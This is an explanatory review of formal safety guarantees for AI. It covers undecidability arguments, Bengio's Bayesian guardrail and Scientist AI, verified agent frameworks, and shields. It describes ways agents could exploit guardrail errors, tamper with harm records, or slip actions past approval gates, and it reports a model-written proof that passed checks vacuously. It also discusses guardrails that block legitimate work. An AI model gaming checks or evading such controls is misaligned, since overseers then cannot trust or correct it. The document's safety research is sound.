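Many tools save time by tracking a range for each quantity instead of its exact value, but the ranges can grow quickly. Omohundro illustrates this with $x - x$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two terms separately allows anything from −1 to 1. If each layer of a network doubled the width of the range in this way, a range 0.001 wide would be more than 1,000 wide after 20 layers. Better methods track how quantities depend on each other, but doing so for every combination takes exponential time.

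Computer arithmetic is another complication, because rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. AI processors may add numbers in a different order on each run. Hatfield-Dodds therefore dismisses proofs that treat these numbers as exact. Omohundro replies that the number formats have precise definitions, so a proof can use ranges wide enough to include every rounding error. He is right in principle, but a reader of Goldhaber and Omohundro warned that for a model with 405 billion parameters the ranges would be too wide to mean anything.

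Omohundro largely concedes the point for the networks behind today's language models and relies instead on the plan he wrote with Tegmark, in which such a network supplies ordinary code and a proof. If it can't, he says, it should not act in a dangerous setting. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software can match machine learning at what it does best, and the same reader thought the requirement would be cripplingly uncompetitive if it applied to every dangerous use. Hatfield-Dodds adds that people can easily turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro's rule would apply to such an agent only where the equipment it controls requires a proof.

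### Do impossibility theorems settle the matter?

Some researchers argue that verifying alignment is mathematically impossible, not just difficult in practice. They usually cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

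*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. For the property "gives a harmful answer to some input", it runs as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure could decide this for every program.
2. Take any program $M$ and any input $w$. Write a new program that first runs $M$ on $w$ and, if that run ever finishes, behaves like some known harmful program.
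3. If $M$ finishes on $w$, the new program is harmful. If $M$ runs forever, the new program never answers, so it is harmless.
4. The procedure would therefore reveal whether $M$ finishes on $w$. Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every program and input.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program, as Kang and Kim noted of Turing's result. For example, it takes one line to prove that a program that prints 0 for every input never prints 1. Proof-carrying code also avoids the theorem's limit, because its checker rejects every program that lacks a valid proof, including some harmless ones. Omohundro, like Kang and Kim, wants engineers to design software with its proof in mind.

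Rice's theorem also assumes programs that can run for an unlimited time with unlimited memory. A neural network that processes a fixed-size input in a fixed number of steps always finishes, so in principle somebody could check every input. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since even 100 yes-or-no inputs give about $10^{30}$ cases.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. It also argues that developers can still build aligned systems from a finite set of operations proved to be aligned, so alignment should come from the architecture instead of a later inspection. The first conclusion follows if "arbitrary model" includes every possible program. The second also requires that combining aligned operations always gives an aligned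 result, which is true for some properties but not others. For example, if operations run one after another, and each stays within a memory limit and releases its memory when it finishes, the whole sequence stays within the limit. But reading a private file and sending a message may each be acceptable, while doing one after the other can leak the file.

Melo and colleagues also want every AI model to be guaranteed to stop after finitely many steps. If the number of steps and the size of the inputs had fixed limits, alignment would be decidable in principle. Alignment would still need a definition, which they assign to a separate "judge function" that captures human values.

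Yao (2025) makes the broadest claim in *The Alignment Trap*, that safe and highly capable AI faces five independent mathematical barriers. The soundest of these is that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. This fits the result of Katz and colleagues, since asking whether a policy is safe on every input is the negation of asking whether a bad input exists. Unless P equals NP, no method can check every policy quickly. Some policies can still be easy to check, and a developer can choose one that comes with a short proof.

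Yao extends the result to systems that may fail occasionally, but only if the permitted failure rate is below the smallest nonzero rate the system could have. For a system with 100 yes-or-no inputs, where all combinations are equally likely, that rate is one bad combination in $2^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Yet Yao puts a requirement of at most one failure in a billion inside the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. One in a billion is about $10^{21}$ times larger than that threshold, and the gap widens as the system takes more inputs. About three billion random tests without a failure would support such a requirement with 95% confidence, provided that real inputs follow the same distribution as the tests. Yao objects that capable systems will seek out the rare failures, which is a good reason to distrust average rates but doesn't support the claim about one in a billion.

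In another theorem, Yao claims that safe policies have measure zero among ReLU networks, so training would almost never find one. A network with a single weight is a counterexample to the general claim. Let it output $\text{ReLU}(wx)$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, and call any output above 1 catastrophic. Every weight $w$ up to 1 is safe, and the set of these weights has infinite measure. In the proof sketch, Yao assumes that a small change to the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe, but at $w = 0.5$ a change of 0.01 leaves this network safe. Yao then infers that a set with no interior has measure zero, which is also false, because the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 contain no interval but have measure 1.

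Yao's own experiment doesn't support the theorem either. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard below the safety threshold. If the safe policies had measure zero, we would expect random sampling to find none.

A third argument is based on counting functions. Four possible inputs allow 16 different yes-or-no functions, and Yao notes that if only one is safe, the safe fraction is 1 in 16 and shrinks extremely fast as inputs are added. This result depends entirely on the premise that only one function is safe. If the specification instead forbids answering "yes" to one particular input, 8 of the 16 functions are safe. Even a tiny safe fraction wouldn't show that safe functions can't be built, because engineers don't pick functions at random. They write working programs even though almost no random string of characters is one.

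Other parts of Yao's case hold within narrower limits. A system that learns about one-in-a-million disasters only from real examples needs millions of observations, but the braking formula for the ground robot came from physics and required no collisions. No finite set of tests catches every unsafe policy, but this is a reason to use proofs. One of Yao's proposals is to limit how capable systems are so that people can still verify them, which is close to what Omohundro recommends for any system that acts in a dangerous setting.

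## Can training itself come with a guarantee?

Verification tools can't prove much about a finished language model, and nobody has a formula for harm that such a proof could use. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to get around both problems by training an AI system to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. He would then prove properties of those estimates and of the training that produces them, without inspecting the finished network.

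### Many theories instead of one world model

The power-grid proof relied on a single world model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start instead from a list of rival theories about how the world works. They assume that one theory on the list is true, but nobody has to know which. Each theory $\tau$ has a prior probability $P(\tau)$, which is its plausibility before any data arrive. After the data $D$, Bayes' rule gives its posterior probability:

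$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P(D \mid \tau')}$$

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of equally wise experts, one of whom is right. A majority vote can overrule the expert who correctly foresees a disaster, but a committee that always follows its most pessimistic member never underestimates the danger. Real theories aren't equally credible, so the cautious rule is to reject an action if any theory that remains plausible assigns it too high a probability of harm.

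Suppose an AI agent runs a dam and proposes opening the gates before a storm. Harm means a flood in the town downstream, and the operator accepts at most a 5% chance of one. Three theories about the river channel start with a prior of 1/3 each: it is clear, silt has narrowed it, or debris has blocked it. Compared with a blocked channel, the data so far are 14 times as likely if the channel is clear and 5 times as likely if silt has narrowed it.

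| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a flood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel is clear | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Silt has narrowed it | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Debris has blocked it | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The products add up to about 0.026, the average prediction, so a guardrail that used the average would let the agent open the gates. If debris has blocked the river, though, the true probability of a flood is 0.40.

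### Independent and dependent data

The first theorem applies when observations are independent draws from one distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product and uses the probability of harm under that theory as its bound. Here the debris theory has the largest product, so the bound is 0.40 and the guardrail rejects the action.

If the true theory has a prior above zero, its posterior eventually becomes the highest and stays highest. From then on, any other theory with a larger product of posterior and probability of harm must have a higher probability of harm, because its posterior is lower. The bound therefore stays at or above the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't establish how much data this takes, so an operator can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

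An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. The second theorem allows for this and applies from the first observation. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for every proposed action,

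$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{\text{kept theories}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory})$$

Like the certificate for the grid, the proof uses a supermartingale, in this case 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. Its expected value never rises, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The true theory's posterior is therefore unlikely ever to fall low enough for the guardrail to drop the theory.

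For 95% confidence at the dam, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.0167. With $\alpha = 0.016$, the guardrail keeps all three theories and rejects the action. Suppose engineers then measure the flow and get readings that are ten times as likely under the first two theories as under the third. The debris theory's posterior falls to about 0.005, the guardrail drops it, and the bound becomes 0.02, so the agent may open the gates. If debris has in fact blocked the river, the chance that the guardrail ever drops the debris theory is at most 5%.

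### The price of caution

The designer has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing which theory is true, so $\alpha$ must be small enough to work even if the true theory is the one with the lowest prior. This is easy with three theories, but a realistic list would include very complex theories with tiny priors. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down and has a prior of $2^{-100}$, 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. A simple theory that overestimates harm and has a prior of 0.01 could then block actions until the evidence had halved its odds about 98 times.

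Bengio and colleagues saw this overcaution in a simulation. An agent chose among ten slot-machine arms for up to 25 rounds, and a payout above a fixed limit made the machine explode. The agent had 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so 95% confidence required $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories.

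They also tested a guardrail that knew the true theory. It prevented nearly all deaths when the permitted risk per action was small enough. It did not when the permitted risk was 10%, because an agent that takes 25 actions at that risk has a 93% chance of dying.

Another problem is that the guardrail learns about harm from records. While the records are accurate, the theory that harm occurred and the theory that somebody recorded harm predict the same data, so no amount of it can show which is right. The guardrail can keep considering both theories, and if the one about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt to tamper. If an attempt succeeded, the data would favour the wrong theory, the one about recorded harm.

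### When no theory on the list is true

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note for the forum LessWrong, argues that the bound is close to circular. The bound requires the true theory to be on the list, and for a system that acts in the open world, checking this amounts to checking that its world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the note under a rule against AI-written text, and the note has no replies there. But its main premise, that the true theory must be on the list, is correct, and Bengio and colleagues state it themselves. In their example, a coin is fair, but the only theories with a prior above zero are that it lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time. The posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

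With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth when the true theory is missing, so the note goes too far in claiming that there is no fallback. The fallback is limited, though, because a theory can predict a river's ordinary flow very well and still be wrong about floods. The charge of circularity is also too strong, since having the true theory somewhere on a long list is a weaker requirement than having one verified model. Bengio's later work extends the list to every model that language, mathematics or computer code can express. This makes the list much more likely to contain the truth, but it also brings in the tiny priors that make the guardrail overcautious.

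Nobody can compute an exact posterior over such a list, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate it. They leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop an agent from finding actions that the network wrongly rates as safe. The network might also develop its own goals and underestimate harm on purpose.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

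*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes up this last possibility. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio leads, released the paper in July 2026. It describes a design called Scientist AI, whose central part, the predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Training pushes the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which depends only on the prior and the data. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest for that reason, although a predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong.

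Like Russell, they worry that language models pick up unintended goals by imitating people. They see training that rewards answers for their effect on human raters as a second source of such goals, and the design tries to block both sources.

It counters imitation by separating facts from people's claims. Measurements, program outputs and proved theorems enter the training data as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a report that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, a page claiming that the Earth is flat is recorded as the fact that a certain society published this claim in 2025. When the predictor explains why somebody made a claim, it must include the claim being true among the possible causes. This trains it in judging facts even in fields such as psychology, where the data are mostly claims. Users can then ask whether something is true rather than what a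 person would say about it.

To block the second route, training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make it happen. A system rewarded for its future accuracy would have a similar reason to make the world easier to predict. Scientist AI's predictor learns only from a fixed set of past data, and developers may not choose between versions of it based on what happened after release. The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers when asked.

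Bengio and colleagues express this idea as a symmetry. Suppose a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and its chance of rising equals whatever probability the predictor gives, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every prediction in this range is accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor should give. The symmetry requires the predicted chance of a rise at +2 to equal the predicted chance of a fall at −2. A predictor that steered the number towards +5 would give a 3/4 chance of a rise whenever the number was below 5 and a 1/4 chance whenever it was above. This violates the symmetry, because the predicted chance of a rise is 3/4 at both +2 and −2. Steering towards 0 satisfies the symmetry, however, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues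 don't analyse.

### The guardrail and the theorem

The predictor also acts as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and if the system stays silent. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

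The rule compares the logarithm of the odds in the two cases. If the risk without an answer were 1%, a rise to 30% would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. A designer who lets the odds double would allow a 10% risk to rise to about 18%. The guarantee therefore limits how much the system adds to the risk, but not the total risk.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces one. It sorts all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior, and uses two quantities:

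- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random starting weights.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

At every step of training,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The bound holds because the dangerous share within each band can't exceed this product, so neither can the average over all bands. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the probability is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

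A simpler result covers only the end of training. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the predictor becomes safe too. The main theorem also covers earlier stages, when a partly trained predictor might be dangerous.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The guarantee depends mainly on this question. Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. They suppose this requires the chatbot to send each user 100 harmful replies and the guardrail to approve every one by mistake. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

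This figure is meant as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce every answer. If one predictor in a million missed slow psychological harm every time, the dangerous share would be at least one in a million, however many replies the harm required.

Their appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow pointing in a random direction in a high-dimensional space. Suppose the space has a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. On average, 1% of the arrow's squared length lies in those 10,000. If a predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 5%, the formula puts the fraction of dangerous predictors below $10^{-8{,}900}$. But if the network's errors are biased towards those dimensions, so that the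 average share is 5%, about half of the predictors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors can stop being rare in this way.

The assumption is also hard to test. A network with random weights almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so sampling random networks shows next to nothing about the low-loss bands where training ends. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching those bands for dangerous predictors with methods from statistical physics. Such a search could refute the assumption by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the assumption even if it found none.

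### The assumptions and their support

The paper reports no experiments. Its main assumptions have the following support:

| Assumption | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | A geometric argument, with no measurements |
| Training does not greatly increase their share | An argument that nothing in training points towards them, with no measurements |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | None in general; designers must check it for each harm and use |
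| Training never rewards or selects for consequences | Developers can write the rule into the training process, but outsiders can hardly test it from behaviour |
| Nobody has slanted the prior or the data towards harm | An argument that this would be difficult and unlikely to happen by accident |
| A correct theory is on the list | An argument that language and code can express any known scientific model |
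| The predictor understands factual statements as people mean them | Indirect evidence from the language skills of existing models |

Only the first two appear in the bound, but the third matters just as much. If the posterior itself were dangerous, predictors very close to it would probably be dangerous too, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be close to 1. Limiting how much each answer can raise the log-odds of harm doesn't guarantee that the posterior is safe. If each of 1,000 answers raised them by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold.

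In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said that the guarantee requires training a model from scratch rather than fine-tuning an existing one. He expected the first prototypes not to meet all the conditions. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune larger models and measure whether they become more honest. These experiments could provide evidence that the method reduces deception, but they couldn't confirm a probability as small as $10^{-8{,}900}$.

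### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem defines safety relative to the posterior, not the truth. If the data contain no sign that a chemical causes cancer, an honest predictor may help someone sell it and still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues also exclude from the guarantee misuse by people and harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computation. They leave attacks through hostile queries to future work, along with whether the guarantee still holds when several predictors interact.

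The predictor might also hold beliefs that it can't express in words. Researchers call the problem of extracting such beliefs eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves it. Bengio argued in an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That is enough for safety only if the system is also unsure whenever it withholds knowledge about harm.

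*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, objects that nobody can learn what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find. For example, causes come before their effects, and people usually describe causes correctly. The original poster answered that a system relying on such assumptions would only index human knowledge. That answer underrates the available data, which include the results of many experiments people have already run. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor could learn from records of any agent's actions. The predictor would still be at a disadvantage on questions that nobody has tested yet.

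The post also warns that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an AI agent to do it. A user can also turn the predictor into an agent, a point Hatfield-Dodds made about AI tools in general. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* concludes that keeping the predictor from becoming an agent is a matter of governance that no theorem about training can settle. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls.

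Bengio accepts that the conversion is easy and wants to use it. He proposes training one network both to choose actions and to judge their harm, because a separately trained agent could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He would also keep the network away from actions where its judgement is uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics would cover such an agent, but the July paper leaves the agent's design to future work and proves nothing about it.

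## Can the software around a model be verified instead?

A language model only outputs text. An ordinary program called an agent framework turns that text into a request, such as paying a bill or deleting a file, and carries it out. Bengio's guarantee depends on how developers trained the model, while Moon and Varshney assume nothing about the model. They verify the framework instead, because it is the kind of conventional software that verification tools already handle.

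### Every action the model could request

The framework accepts only requests of a fixed type, such as "read this file" or "call this tool", each with its arguments. Moon and Varshney work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the model as a procedure with no code, which may return any request of that type. The verifier must therefore check the framework against every possible request, including those from a model trying to break the rules. Moon and Varshney call this method containment verification.

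A policy $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ is a condition on a single step, where $s$ is the framework's state before the step, $a$ is the model's request, $e$ is the effect that the framework produces (possibly none) and $s'$ is the state afterwards. The soundness theorem has two premises, which relate the real program to a simpler abstract model of it:

1. In the abstract model, every step obeys the policy, whatever requests arrive.
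2. The program refines the abstract model. The two start in matching states. Whenever the program handles a request from a matching state, the abstract model can handle the same request with a matching effect and end in a matching state. If the abstract step obeys its policy, the program's step obeys the real one.

The conclusion is that for every sequence of requests $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ and every step $i$,

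$$\Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) \text{ holds.}$$

The proof is by induction. The program and the abstract model match at the start, and by the second premise, if they match at one step, they match at the next. Every step of the program therefore has a counterpart in the abstract model. That counterpart obeys the policy by the first premise, so the program's step does too. A corollary extends the result to the outside world if every real effect the agent can cause corresponds to one of the effects $e$ in the theorem.

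### A payment tool with a daily limit

Suppose an agent may pay up to £100 of bills a day. The abstract model keeps a list of the payments sent today. The program keeps only a running total, and the two match when the total equals the sum of the list. The program pays if the requested amount is above zero and would not take the total past £100. Otherwise it does nothing.

| Request | Total before | Program's response | Total after |
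|---|---|---|---|
| £60 | £0 | Pays | £60 |
| £50 | £60 | Refuses (would reach £110) | £60 |
| £40 | £60 | Pays | £100 |
| £1 | £100 | Refuses (would reach £101) | £100 |
| −£50 | £100 | Refuses (not above zero) | £100 |

At the start of the day the list is empty and the total is zero, so they match. Suppose they match before some request. If the program pays, the abstract model adds the same amount to its list, and the program has already checked that the new total is at most £100. If the program refuses, neither changes. Either way they still match and the limit still holds, so the same argument applies to the next request, regardless of why the AI model makes it.

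The last row shows why the verifier has to check every value. If the programmer had checked only the upper limit, the request for −£50 would pass and the recorded total would fall to £50. Even if the bank ignored the negative payment, the model could then send another £50, making £150 in one day. A tester might never try a negative amount, but the verifier has to include negative amounts, and the proof fails because the total no longer matches the list. But the proof would succeed if the policy required only that the recorded total never exceed £100, because the faulty program satisfies that rule.

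The program must also handle requests one at a time. If two requests for £60 arrive together and the program checks both before recording either, £120 leaves the account. Moon and Varshney leave concurrency out of their model. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a permission system whose core handles one call at a time and charges it against the limit before the tool runs. They proved properties of this core in Lean. The charge stands even if the call seems to fail, because a £60 payment that times out may still have gone through. If the system restored the £60, the model could send another £100, for a total of £160 that day. The drawback is that only £40 of the limit remains even if the payment did fail.

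### What Moon and Varshney verified

PocketFlow is an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. Moon and Varshney verified its main loop, with four kinds of action, against three rules: the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and takes no more than a fixed number of steps. The Dafny compiler then turned the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden requests, the Python version recorded only permitted effects.

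The theorem expresses the first rule as a condition on text: every recorded path starts with the name of the workspace folder. That condition alone also allows `/workspace/../secrets`, which starts with `/workspace` but leads outside the folder. Another part of the system would have to resolve such paths before the check.

Anthropic's Claude models wrote the specification, the model of the program and the proof. For the safety property, the pipeline gave the model only the interface, because a model with access to the code may write a specification that just describes what the code does. The pipeline then applied three tests: Dafny had to accept the files as well formed, the proof had to fail when the pipeline removed its main invariant, and the proof had to fail when a language model introduced a plausible mistake into it.

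Moon and Varshney made four runs on two small workflows. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

One of these proofs passed all three tests even though part of it was vacuous. The second workflow let an agent read only approved documents, but the template for the safety property had fields for files and tool calls and none for documents. With access to the code, the model identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every tool call is on the approved list was then true only because there were no tool calls, and no rule covered the documents. Without access to the code, the model used the tool-call list to represent documents, so the proof covered the intended rule.

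*Pre-QED* (2026) describes the same danger for software libraries, where AI agents often prove that one existing test program never reaches an error. The proof covers only that program's way of using the library. In the paper's example, a program that reads twice from the same file handle triggers a memory error that the original proof did not cover.

### What survives a new model

Because the proof covers every request, the payment limit still holds if operators retrain the model or replace it with a more capable one. It also holds if an attacker takes control of the model through instructions hidden in a web page. Only the framework and its tools now have to stay as they were when analysed.

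A change to the policy needs a new analysis, even if it only widens a permission. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, the software checks two single-use permissions in order, the first for deleting B and the second for deleting A. The agent can delete A and then B. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up and the agent can no longer delete B, although it can now delete A twice. In a set of 51 revisions, their checks certified all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. They treat safety as a separate question, since a change can preserve every workflow and still permit something forbidden.

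The guarantee also gets weaker as the permitted actions get broader. If one permitted action is "run this shell command", a rule about actions excludes very little. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such agents that checks what each command does. The system runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". It makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows all of those actions.

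In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it and then repeats the upload command. The system allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy passed the inventory's "sensitive" label to the report. The Lean proofs cover the rules for abstract actions, and one shows that adding permissive rules never overrides a denial. They don't cover the translation, which Sistla and colleagues tested on randomly generated sequences of file operations. If the translation misses a copy, the system may allow an upload that it should block.

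On two benchmarks for coding agents, the system blocked every attack within its scope, but it also blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Its scope excludes attacks through channels it can't trace in detail, such as databases, and attacks that break no data-flow rule.

### Effects that get past the gate

All these proofs assume that effects cannot bypass the verified controls. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) examined six widely used agent frameworks, five of which can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, while one action was waiting for approval, another from the same step could still go ahead, and clicking "reject" came too late to stop it. In experiments with real models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a more natural customer-service benchmark, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault did not show up.

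Khan's remedy is a separate program that must approve every effect. Khan verified a model of the program's core, then compared that model with the real code over 12 million operations and found no difference. This is good evidence about the code, but not proof. The operating system can force network traffic through the program, but a malicious tool might still use shared files or memory to get around it.

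### Harm within the rules

The payment program would let an agent send a fraudster £100 every day without breaking its limit. More detailed rules can reduce such harm. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for customer-service agents, including that an order must belong to the customer and that the customer must have confirmed the exact exchange. They proved in Lean that their program allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal version of the rules.

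In simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without this guard and none with it. When the guard explained its refusals, the agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the guard, a difference that could be due to chance.

A second benchmark shows that a stricter policy can also prevent useful work. When Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it, the success rate of attacks that directly instructed the agent to do harm fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changing data.

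The proof takes the customer's confirmation as given. In the customer-service experiments, another language model produced the confirmations, and an audit found that some were wrong.

The proof also doesn't cover what the agent tells people. Attacks that caused harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel conversations, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones. Moon and Varshney's method has the same gap. Whether a message deceives or manipulates someone depends on its meaning, which a rule about typed requests doesn't capture.

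### Shields for learned controllers

Researchers were guarding untrusted controllers with verified software before language-model agents existed. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017) construct a "shield" that either gives a learning system a list of safe actions or replaces its unsafe choices. They treat safety as a game against the environment, in which a state is unsafe if it breaks the specification or if the environment could force a violation from there whatever the system does. The shield forbids every action that could lead to an unsafe state.

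The paper's example is a tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds up to 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep its position for three seconds after each switch. Opening it can therefore add up to 6 litres before the controller can close it again. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that, given its model of the tank, the shield prevents every violation and forbids no more than necessary. Like Moon and Varshney's framework, a shield treats the learned policy as a black box, so it still works after the policy is retrained. *Follow the STARs* (2025) also emphasises this black-box treatment. But a shield needs a world model to predict where each action could lead. If the valve actually let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres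 and flood the room. The payment program only has to add up its own payments, so its proof doesn't require predicting what anyone does with the money.

### Runtime contracts and distributed proofs

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues for a design in which the software around an agent blocks dangerous actions and demands evidence of good ones. For example, an agent that claims to have fixed a bug would have to supply a passing test run. This would catch false claims, but only those that a program can check.

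Their formal result, which is standard, is that monitors watching separate kinds of events can run side by side without weakening each other's guarantees. The rest of their case is empirical. They reviewed 52 incidents and judged that working controls would have fully prevented 40 of them. That judgement supports building such controls, but it doesn't show that any particular control works.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) models a hierarchy in which a parent process approves a joint change only if every component agrees and the shared rules hold. A theorem checked in Lean shows that the whole hierarchy meets its specification if each component and each connecting process meets its own conditions. Another theorem, which assumes nothing about the AI agents in a team, shows that their joint output stays safe if it starts out safe and every change passes the parent's check.

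One of Gopinath's examples shows how little such a theorem may guarantee. Two agents share a budget of 10, and their supervisor signs off only on totals of 5 or less. The first agent spends 2 with the supervisor's signature. The second receives permission to act alone and spends 6. The gate allows this because the total of 8 is within the budget, although the supervisor would have refused it.

Gopinath also proposes a network of Lean checkers that would verify changes on many machines as they happen. Nobody has yet built the network or proved that the changes it approved would match what the agents did.

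## What happens to a guarantee after release?

The verified payment limit still holds if the AI model is replaced, because its proof covers every request that any model could make. Most guarantees assume one particular network, sensors in a certain condition, or people with certain habits, and all of these can change once the system is in use.

| What changes | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
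| The system itself | The owner retrains the warehouse robot on last month's data | The system stays as analysed |
| The world, for unrelated reasons | A cold winter raises the demand for electricity | The world model is accurate |
| The world, because of the release | Workers learn that the robot always gives way, and step in front of it | Other actors behave as modelled |

The last kind of change is endogenous, meaning that the release itself causes it as people, institutions and other systems adapt. It can also undermine the specification, since people may come to want different things as they use the system.

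When an assumption fails, the property may still hold. The workers who step in front of the robot may never get hurt, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect that.

### When the system changes

Most of today's language models do not learn from their conversations. A developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it, so until the next version comes out, users get the same model that the evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that evaluations will go out of date once models continue to learn during use.

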